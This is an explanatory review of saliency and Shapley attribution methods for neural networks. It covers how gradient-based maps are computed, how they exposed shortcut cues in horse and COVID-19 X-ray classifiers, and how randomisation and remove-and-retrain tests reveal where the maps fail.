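# Saliency and Shapley attribution beyond classifiers: what these methods explain and where they fail

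## What do saliency and Shapley methods explain, and which networks go beyond classification?

Saliency and Shapley methods score how much each part of a neural network's input contributed to its output. A saliency map shows the score of each pixel in an image as a heat map. A Shapley value scores one feature of an input, such as a column in a table of loan applicants, by averaging the feature's effect on the output over every order in which the features could become known. SHAP is the best-known family of methods for computing Shapley values. Researchers developed both kinds of method mainly on classifiers, which are networks that sort images or table rows into categories.

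Many networks do something other than classify. Some pass their intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly, some return the solution to an optimisation problem, and some choose the next move in a game. People who build or use these networks would also like explanations, but most existing methods were developed alongside classifiers.

### Attributions and their vocabulary

A trained network is a function that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, into one or more output numbers, such as a score for each category of object. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of scores, one per input number, each giving that number's contribution to the network's prediction. An attribution explains the prediction for a single example, so each new picture needs its own.

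We can introduce most of the vocabulary with a toy network from the same paper. The network returns the smaller of its two inputs, so for inputs of 1 and 3 it outputs 1.

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Raising the 1 slightly raises the output by the same amount, while raising the 3 slightly has no effect, so the gradient is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. These values are correct for small changes, but it would be odd to conclude from them that the second input contributed nothing, since replacing the 3 with a 0 would make the output 0.

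A baseline, the reference input that stands for "feature absent", makes the comparison in that last thought explicit. Against a baseline of 0 and 0, the output rises from 0 to 1, and an attribution divides that rise between the inputs. Against a baseline of 3 and 3, the output falls from 3 to 1, and the first input is assigned the whole fall because it is the only one that differs from its baseline. The network and the input are the same in both cases, so the change in attribution comes from the baseline alone.

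An attribution satisfies completeness if its scores add up to the output minus the baseline output. Completeness does not determine how credit is divided among the inputs. With both baseline inputs set to 0, Sundararajan and colleagues give two complete attributions. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input and credits the first input with the entire increase in output. The Shapley method credits each input with half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

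The toy network has one output, but a real network may have a thousand, so someone has to choose which number to explain. This number is called the target scalar. The choice takes some thought even for classifiers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images that maximise the score of a chosen class. They used the raw class score rather than the probability derived from it, because the probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

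Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution matches what drives the output. It is much harder to check than completeness. One common test alters the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the class score drops, but the altered picture may resemble nothing in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but a network may reasonably use the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of distinguished between a faulty attribution method, a faulty network, and side effects of altering the data.

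### Why a classifier suits these methods

Simonyan and colleagues set out to rank the pixels of a given image by their influence on a classifier's score for a given class. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the weights would give the ranking. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum overall, but a weighted sum approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. A single backward pass computes all of them.

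The request makes sense for a classifier because most of what an attribution needs is already settled. The whole input is available before the computation begins, and the network doesn't change it. The computation is a single pass from input to output, so there is no need to choose which stage to explain. The score of the top class is an obvious scalar to attribute. Images also have a customary baseline, the all-black picture, for which the class score is usually close to zero. Tabular classifiers share most of these conveniences and have the further advantage of named inputs, such as "income" and "age".

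### Networks that iterate, optimise or plan

A recurrent network applies one block of layers repeatedly to an internal state. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), one such network was trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 30 iterations and then solved a far larger maze in 10,000 iterations, the equivalent of 100,004 convolutional layers. Its output marks a route through the maze position by position, so computing an attribution requires choosing a position as well as an iteration.

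Looped transformers bring the same idea to the architecture behind today's large language models. An ordinary transformer sends its input through each layer once. A looped transformer feeds the hidden state from the end of a block of layers back to the start of the block, which multiplies the depth without adding parameters. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trains such models to walk on a graph. The input lists the next node for every node and gives a starting node, and the correct answer is the node eight steps from the start. One model ran its two-layer block eight times and another ran it six times, and training checked only the final answer.

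Algorithm unrolling starts from a procedure that people already understand and turns it into a network. *Algorithm Unrolling* (Monga, Li and Eldar, 2019) traces the approach to Gregor and LeCun's work on sparse coding, the task of rebuilding a signal from as few patterns as possible in a large dictionary. A standard algorithm for this, ISTA, repeatedly applies a linear correction to its current guess, then shrinks every coefficient towards zero and sets the small ones to exactly zero. A network layer also applies a linear operation followed by a simple nonlinear one, so Gregor and LeCun wrote each repetition as a layer and stacked a fixed number of layers. They then trained the matrices and the shrinkage threshold on signals paired with their correct sparse codes. The resulting network, LISTA ("learned ISTA"), reached a given level of performance about 20 times faster than an accelerated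 version of ISTA. Engineers have since unrolled other algorithms to reconstruct magnetic resonance scans, sharpen blurred photographs and separate voices in a recording.

A network can also learn to return an optimiser's solution without having to reproduce the optimiser's steps. In *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023) give a small example in which a network takes the data of a least-squares problem and estimates the minimising point. Training penalises the distance between the estimate and the true minimising point. Their own network is unrolled, but the same training objective could be used with any other design. As they observe, this is ordinary supervised learning with the optimum as the label, and it places little or no restriction on the intermediate layers.

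A learned optimiser outputs a series of updates, unlike the previous network, which outputs solutions. At each of thousands of training steps, it might take the current gradient for each weight of an image classifier and return the change to make to that weight. Its later inputs therefore depend on its earlier outputs. The same is true of an agent that plans, such as a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network outputs a single move, but the reason for that move may be a position twenty moves ahead that is not yet on the screen.

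### Input influence and procedure

In the graph-walk example, the inputs that matter to the answer are the starting node and the links on the path from it. Rearranging links elsewhere in the graph doesn't change the correct answer. The network might follow the path one step per loop, although the model with six loops can't do that for all of an eight-step walk. Or it might work out where two steps lead from each node, use that to find where four lead, and then eight, which takes only three rounds. Both procedures reach the same node and depend on the same links, so knowing which inputs mattered isn't enough to determine which procedure the network followed.

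Sundararajan and colleagues make this indifference a requirement for good attribution methods and call it implementation invariance. Under this requirement, two networks that return the same output for every input should get identical attributions, however differently they compute. Some well-known methods violate it. A method that meets it will give the step-by-step walker and the doubler the same input scores, provided that the two agree on every input, including the partial or altered inputs that the method tries. The requirement is deliberate, because the aim is to understand input-output behaviour, and differences in internal wiring don't matter for that. Scores for a network's internal components can still differ, since two procedures will generally have different components to score.

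Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, find the same division in the history of the field. They connect Integrated Gradients, SHAP and related methods with the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" Mechanistic interpretability, a later line of research, developed around the question "How did my model solve this general class of problems?" An answer to the second question ought to hold across many inputs, and Sharkey and colleagues judge understanding partly by whether it lets someone predict the network's behavior on untried inputs. In one of their examples, a small transformer learned to add numbers modulo a fixed value using a method based on Fourier transforms, where people would use carries. Both numbers matter to the sum under either method, so knowing that they matter doesn't reveal which method the network uses.

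Knowing a procedure also doesn't tell us which parts of an input influenced a given output. Someone who knows every line of ISTA still has to calculate which part of a particular signal produced a particular coefficient.

### The claim that unrolled networks are interpretable by construction

Many researchers consider the procedure an unrolled network follows to be known before training starts. Monga and colleagues describe the trained network as the original algorithm with better-tuned parameters. Their comparison of techniques rates the interpretability of unrolled networks "high", the same as classical iterative algorithms, and that of generic deep networks "low". Gao and Guan (2023), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning*, class unrolled networks as inherently interpretable, and *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) repeats the claim almost unchanged.

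The claim has some merit. An engineer can say what each layer of LISTA is for, which nobody can say of an arbitrary layer in an arbitrary network. Theory also gives the claim some support. In ISTA, the two matrices in each step have a fixed relation to each other and to the dictionary, which training can break in LISTA. Monga and colleagues report a proof that, under mild assumptions, any LISTA network that recovers the true sparse code must approach this relation as the number of layers grows. But the proof concerns the limit of many layers, while LISTA is useful in practice because it needs only a few.

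Hadou and colleagues examined the intermediate steps of a network made by unrolling gradient descent, the algorithm that repeatedly steps downhill. Each layer learned its own direction. On a toy problem, ordinary gradient descent moved toward the minimum, while the trained network's estimate wandered, sometimes in the opposite direction, and then jumped to a nearly optimal point in the last layer or two. When they added noise at the third step, gradient descent recovered, but the network finished farther from the minimum than it had started. These results may not carry over to LISTA, because the problem was simple and each layer contained a small general-purpose network, a looser design than LISTA's. Still, the network had the form of a descent algorithm and gave good answers without descending. To make it descend, they had to add a training constraint that each layer bring the estimate closer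 to the optimum on average.

A similar question is whether a looped transformer, which repeats the same block, also repeats the same algorithm. *Inside the Loop* (2026) treats it as an open question whether such a model advances the solution by a fixed number of steps per iteration or merely imitates a deeper stack of separate layers. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* decoded a provisional answer after every loop of its graph-walking models and found that the same model can reach its target along different trajectories. It concluded that shared weights do not guarantee the same algorithm in each loop. The decoding layer was trained only to read the final state, so a strange provisional answer is weaker evidence than it looks, but the decoded answers did not advance regularly by one step per loop.

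Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, distinguish two kinds of algorithmic interpretation. An architecture has a "generic" interpretation if the same algorithmic description fits every setting of its parameters. A trained network has a "specific" one if its actual parameter values correspond to an explicit algorithm. Unrolling gives a network a generic interpretation, but ordinary training may then move the parameters to values with no clear relation to the algorithm that inspired the design. Monga and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem, noting that networks with separate parameters for each layer depart from the original algorithm and may lose its convergence guarantees. Zhang and colleagues propose starting from parameters that implement a known algorithm exactly and limiting how far training can move them, and they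 apply this method to a texture classifier. They claim only that the trained network "roughly" keeps its original interpretation. This caution is justified because a small change in parameters gives reason to expect the same procedure, but confirming it would still require examining the trained network.

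## How are saliency maps computed, and what have they revealed about image classifiers?

Most saliency methods start from the gradient of the target scalar, usually the score of one class, with respect to the pixels. They differ in where they evaluate the gradient, what they multiply it by, and how they carry it back through the layers. In the formulas below, x is the image as a list of pixel values, xᵢ is one of them, and F(x) is the target scalar.

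### The gradient and its blind spot

Simonyan and colleagues score each pixel by the size of its derivative:

|∂F(x)/∂xᵢ|

A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest. The formula comes from the linear approximation described earlier, in which the derivatives act as weights. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative moves the class score a lot. They expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they entered a 2013 competition on locating objects in photographs to test this. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map as a sample of the object's colours, used a segmentation program to find the rest of the object, and drew a box around it. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. The winner had trained on object locations, whereas their network was trained only on image labels, so the maps carried some information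 about location.

A derivative measures sensitivity, which is not the same as contribution. In a linear model, a feature with weight 0.5 and value 4 adds 2 to the output, and people who debug such models routinely look at these products. The analogue for a deep network is gradient times input:

xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

These scores add up exactly to the output of a linear model with no constant term, but for a deep network they are only as accurate as the linear approximation they rely on.

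The approximation can fail badly even with a single input. The function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. Sundararajan and colleagues build it from one ReLU, the standard network unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. But the output is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0, and x is the only input that could account for the difference. Engineers call this flattening saturation. In an image classifier, it could give the most convincing part of a picture a low score, because the class score has already levelled off and a little more evidence hardly changes it.

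### Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by collecting gradients on the way to the input as well as at the input itself. With b for the baseline, the score of pixel i is:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the picture fades in from the baseline. The integral is the pixel's average gradient during the fade, and the factor in front is the total change in the pixel's value.

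In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, x goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of this path and 0 for the second half, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness because adding up the slope along a path recovers the total change in output, even with many inputs. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, and they advise checking the total and adding steps if it is off.

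They tried the method on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The high-magnitude scores fell on a few spots that looked like lesions, and were negative inside each spot and positive around its edge. They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. That reading is plausible, but they did not alter any lesions to test it.

Gradient maps also tend to look speckled, because the gradient can change sharply between almost identical images. *SmoothGrad* (2017) deals with this by making n copies of the image, adding fresh random noise εₖ to each one, and averaging their maps M:

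(1/n) × Σₖ M(x + εₖ)

The speckle differs from copy to copy and largely cancels out, while the stable part of the map remains. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) reports that the original SmoothGrad experiments produced sharper maps with noise of about 10–20% of the range of pixel values. A small drawback is that the result describes a neighbourhood of the image instead of the image alone. SmoothGrad also does little about saturation. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would almost never push x from 2 to below 1, so the average gradient would stay close to 0. However, averaging can be combined with Integrated Gradients, and the *SmoothGrad* paper reports that the combination produces more coherent pictures.

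*Grad-CAM* (2016) works inside the network instead of at the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a stack of small grids, each of which records where in the picture some learned pattern appears. Let Aₖ be one of these grids. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of Aₖ and averages over the cells to get a single weight wₖ for the grid. The map is the weighted sum of the grids, with negative values set to zero:

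max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

The reasoning is that late layers respond to whole objects and their parts but still keep a rough record of position. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, that record is often a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. Stretching the grid to the size of the image makes it smoother but adds no detail.

Some methods instead change the backward pass, the computation that carries the output signal back to the pixels. Ordinary backpropagation lets the signal through a ReLU only if that unit was active for this image. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative signals, which gives cleaner outlines, but later randomisation tests cast doubt on how much those outlines depend on what the network has learned. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed to the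 next. If a unit's share is 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output. DeepLIFT, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), compares the input with a reference and replaces each unit's gradient with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the saturation example, the output rises by 1 while the input rises by 2, so this ratio is 1/2. Multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives 1, the same answer as Integrated Gradients. But LRP and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance.

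### A horse classifier that relied on a source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 object categories. One was a deep network that had already been trained on a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that is not a neural network and applies a linear rule to statistics of small image patches. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

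The deep network's map showed relevance on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was strongest in the lower left corner, where some of the photographs carry a tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers had used the dataset for most of a decade without noticing.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. Deliberately changing an input to observe the effect on the output is called an intervention, and it provides much stronger evidence than the map that suggested it. These edits do not show how much of the 80.5% the tag accounts for. Most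 horse pictures have no tag, so the classifier must have used other cues as well.

They developed a procedure called SpRAy to look for those cues. It shrinks the maps of many images to a common size and sorts similar maps into clusters. The maps for horse pictures fell into four clusters. The relevance lay on a horse and rider in one cluster, and on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of equestrian sport in another. It centred on the tag in the remaining two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones.

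SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network, which had done well on the horses. The network accepts only square images, so a program pads the borders of other pictures to make them square. For photographs of aeroplanes, the padding is usually a plain strip of blue sky, and the network had learned to use the strip as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing how the program filled the borders strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected maps for all 20 categories by eye and missed the shortcut, which suggests that a handful of sensible-looking maps is weak evidence that a classifier has no shortcuts.

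### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to see what they had learned. Their first dataset took its positive cases from a repository of 408 X-rays, collected from figures in scientific publications and from websites, and its negative cases from a repository of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

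The networks performed well on new X-rays from the same two sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. Training on the Spanish X-rays and testing on the first dataset produced a similar gap, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. Simpler models did no better.

To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues computed maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. They used COVID-negative X-rays from the training data as baselines, so each map explained how a network's output for one X-ray differed from its typical output for a negative one. Some maps highlighted the lungs, which may reflect real signs of disease. But the maps frequently highlighted laterality markers, the letters that indicate the patient's left or right side, and these differed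 in style between the two sources. Other highlighted areas included arrows drawn on the published images, the edges of the images, and the diaphragm.

They also trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives, and positives into negatives. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also often added or removed markers and altered the image borders. This independent check can reveal differences that a saliency map might miss. It mainly describes the data, since a classifier need not use every difference, but the COVID-19 classifiers did reliably assign the altered images to their new class.

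In the most direct test, again an intervention, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in log odds, the scale on which the network adds up evidence for COVID-19. The positive X-ray's log odds fell by 5.63 and the negative one's rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Swapping the markers had a far larger effect than almost all of 1,000 control swaps of random patches of the same size (p = 0.001 and p = 0.005). In another test, they moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive ones. That raised the log odds by 6.57, again much more than random patches did. Because these results come from individual X-rays, they show that the networks used the shortcuts but not how often a shortcut decided the diagnosis.

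DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. This conclusion rests mainly on the performance lost at the new hospitals, together with evidence that some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, work at new hospitals too. The maps alone could not support it. If some shortcuts do work at new hospitals, even a good result at an outside hospital doesn't rule them out.

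Researchers have since looked for shortcuts without using saliency maps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detector networks that test whether a particular feature, such as image sharpness, is enough to separate positive from negative cases. Sharpness and contrast were each enough in COVIDx, an early open dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. How the data are collected seems to matter a great deal.

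### How well maps locate disease on chest X-rays

A saliency map that leads a researcher to suspect a classifier relies on a laterality marker can be useful even if such maps are only occasionally right, because the researcher can confirm the suspicion by editing the image. A doctor using a map to locate disease needs it to be right nearly every time.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) tested seven saliency methods on ten common findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference. Three other radiologists then marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark, as *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) explains. One measure was the hit rate, the share of findings for which the most highlighted point falls inside the outline. All seven methods did worse than the radiologists. For Grad-CAM, the gap was widest for findings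 that were small or had complicated shapes, and its maps were more accurate when the network was more confident.

Recent results on the same question are not much better. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports hit rates for 520 findings on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Radiologists scored 88.8%. Grad-CAM scored 57.5% on DenseNet-121, the convolutional design that DeGrave and colleagues used, and 38.1% on a vision transformer. Across all findings with a reference outline or box, maps for DenseNet-121 scored 48.7% at the hospital whose X-rays the model had trained on, but only 32.7% on X-rays from two hospitals in Vietnam.

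The average hides large differences between diseases. For an enlarged heart, DenseNet-121 had a hit rate of 96.4% at its home hospital. But the heart is large and always in roughly the same place, so a map could score well without giving a doctor much information.

Newer methods improve on Grad-CAM, though from a low starting point. Many of these comparisons use a stricter measure, intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the map and the radiologist's region share, divided by the area they cover together. *DD-CAM* (2026) searches for a minimal set of the network's grids that preserves its decision. It reaches an IoU of 0.263 on a public set of chest X-rays, 4.4 times the figure for Grad-CAM, which implies that Grad-CAM scores about 0.06. *CLARiTy* (2025) builds localisation into a vision transformer, without using gradients. On lung nodules, which are small, it scores 0.231 when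 a box must reach an IoU of 0.5 to count, while no earlier method in the comparison scores above 0.013.

Two other recent papers report much better results. *HybridCATNet* reports an IoU of 0.812 between Grad-CAM maps of its own pneumonia detector and radiologists' annotations on 300 random X-rays, more than ten times the figure that *DD-CAM* implies for Grad-CAM. The networks, diseases and annotations differ, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, and an independent group should repeat the measurement before anyone relies on it. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 maps and found at least partial agreement with the expected region in 95% of them. Partial agreement is a generous standard, and all 100 maps came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly. Even so, in 9% of the maps the clinicians saw signs that the network had responded to image artifacts.

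All these scores share the weakness of box tests mentioned earlier, which is that a faithful map scores a miss if the network relies on something outside the box, such as a laterality marker. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) points out that agreement with a radiologist's box also cannot show whether a map is related to the network's prediction, so a map that highlights the lungs regardless of what the network computes may score a hit. Another problem is that, in the widely used set the paper examines, a single radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes after seeing the name of the finding.

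One recent design makes it possible to tell whether a map is wrong or the network is using the wrong part of the image. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) cuts each X-ray into 64 square patches, runs the same network on each patch separately, and averages the 64 scores to get the diagnosis. Each patch's contribution can be read directly from its score, so it doesn't have to be estimated. The classifier is about as accurate as an ordinary one built on the same network. Its highest-scoring point falls inside the radiologists' outline 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary version, so a more faithful map does seem to help. But it still misses more than half of the time. At least for this classifier, inaccurate maps can't explain all the misses, because the patches that most influence the diagnosis are often not the ones a radiologist would choose.

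## When do saliency maps mislead about an image classifier?

Saliency maps led researchers to suspect that classifiers were relying on the source tag in the horse photographs and the laterality markers in the X-rays, and editing the images confirmed it. These cases show that maps can be right, but not how often a convincing map is wrong. That rate is hard to measure because nobody has the correct map for a real network and photograph to compare against.

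Researchers test saliency methods indirectly. They check whether the map changes when they scramble the network's weights, whether accuracy falls when they delete the highlighted pixels, and whether the map highlights a cue they planted. Popular methods have done badly on each of these tests. The fault can lie with the method, the test, or the conclusion a person draws from the map.

### Scrambling the network

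A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that explains that learning should change if someone replaces the weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on Inception v3, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, from the output back to the first layer, and recomputed the maps at each stage. They ran the same test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits or small pictures of clothing.

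Randomizing the classifier's weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps. Guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when every weight was random, and so did the maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images, which they could do only by memorising them, and did no better than guessing on new images. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

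An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, produces pictures much like guided backpropagation maps. Adebayo and colleagues show how an untrained network can also do this. In a single convolutional layer with random weights, the gradient at a pixel depends on which units around it are active. The pattern of active units is the same throughout a uniform patch of sky but changes at the outline of a bird, so the outline appears in the map. This is a fault of the method, because someone who sees a crisp bird in the map will naturally think the network has recognised one.

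In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed close to the original. But when the ranking took account of sign, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value or its difference from the baseline, so the image stays visible in the map whatever the gradient is. If a digit has a black background and the baseline is also black, every background pixel scores zero for any network. The scores did depend on what the network had learned, but a person looking at the map would have had trouble seeing that.

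### Objections to the randomisation test

A saliency map might look the same before and after training because the network responds to the same part of the image both times. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. A random network may respond to the digit too, and then a correct map highlights the digit both before and after training. ImageNet photographs, which usually have one object in the centre, may have the same problem.

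They designed tasks for which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to identify the incomplete digits. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify the one belonging to a particular group of five classes. Guided backpropagation maps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while maps for a random network highlighted both pictures. So guided backpropagation maps can depend on what a network has learned. But the evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, and on an ordinary photograph of a single object, a user still can't tell whether training affected the outline in the map.

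Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. A method that output new random noise each time would get an almost perfect score, because its maps before and after randomisation would have nothing in common. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be partly why they score well.

Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, which has such connections, its class scores still correlated with the original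 ones, so a faithful map ought to stay similar too.

To see how much the choice of test matters, they also replaced the most highlighted patches in 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the class score fell. On this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, almost the reverse of the earlier ranking. Several of the paper's authors helped develop LRP, and blurring removes edges, which may favour methods that highlight them. Still, the two tests can't both rank faithfulness reliably.

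These arguments explain why a map might stay similar when only part of the network is randomised. They don't explain why guided backpropagation maps stayed similar when every layer was randomised, although Yona and Greenfeld's objection might. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a pass-or-fail check on whether the weights affect the map at all. That seems the right use for it, but passing is weak evidence in a map's favour because noise also passes.

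### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis tested many places separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, since saliency maps and several newer techniques give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its own demonstration runs BERT, a language model, with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's internal patterns correlated with whether a review was positive, although it had learned nothing. The usual correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations, but not effects that are large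 compared with chance and still no larger than those in a random network.

The proposed remedy turns the randomisation test into a statistical one. For example, a researcher who claims that a network's maps concentrate on the object would measure that concentration for the trained network and for randomised copies of it. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test can take little compute. The paper applies the test to probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read information from a network's internal activity. In that setting, the test removed some false findings and made other effects much smaller. For saliency maps, the paper relies on earlier experiments, such as those of Adebayo and colleagues.

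The result still depends on which networks the trained network is compared with. If random networks also respond to the object in the centre of a photograph, a trained network may do no better than they do, even when its maps are correct. The paper lists other comparisons, such as partly trained networks and networks with only one block randomised, each of which rules out a different explanation of the result.

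*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. It also argues, more fundamentally, that the evidence often fits several incompatible explanations equally well. In a simple case, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley method give different scores for the toy network that returns the smaller of its two inputs. More careful statistics can't settle which method is right until someone specifies what the scores are supposed to predict.

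### Deleting pixels and retraining

One way to test a saliency map is to delete the pixels it marks as important and check whether this hurts the classifier more than deleting others. The test can mislead if the classifier fails mainly because the damaged picture looks unfamiliar. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on similarly damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information had survived, but the original network couldn't use it.

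Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), deletes the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measures their accuracy. Accuracy should fall further when the map is better. They trained five networks for each combination of method and percentage, on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs.

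One experiment tested feature rankings on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. The features were ranked exactly backwards, with the useless ones first. Deleting features from the top of this list quickly reduced the accuracy of a model that was not retrained, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

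On all three photograph collections, gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than deleting pixels at random, whatever percentage of pixels was deleted. They also did no better than a simple edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad was worse than random too, but two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from each noisy copy of the image before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores across copies.

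The three basic methods did worse than random deletion partly because pixels were ranked by signed scores. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, all three did slightly better than random. Squaring removes the minus signs, so strongly negative pixels move from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Simonyan and colleagues also ignored the sign. "Worse than random" therefore applies to signed scores, while "barely better than random", which is still a poor result, is a fairer description of the maps that people usually look at.

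### What the retrained network measures

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a map correctly shows that a horse classifier relies on a source tag. If a researcher deletes the tag from every photograph and retrains, the new network can learn to recognise horses by their legs and heads, and its accuracy may hardly fall. ROAR would then give a correct map a bad score. ROAR measures whether the deleted pixels held information that the remaining pixels can't replace, so the score depends on the photographs as much as on the original network.

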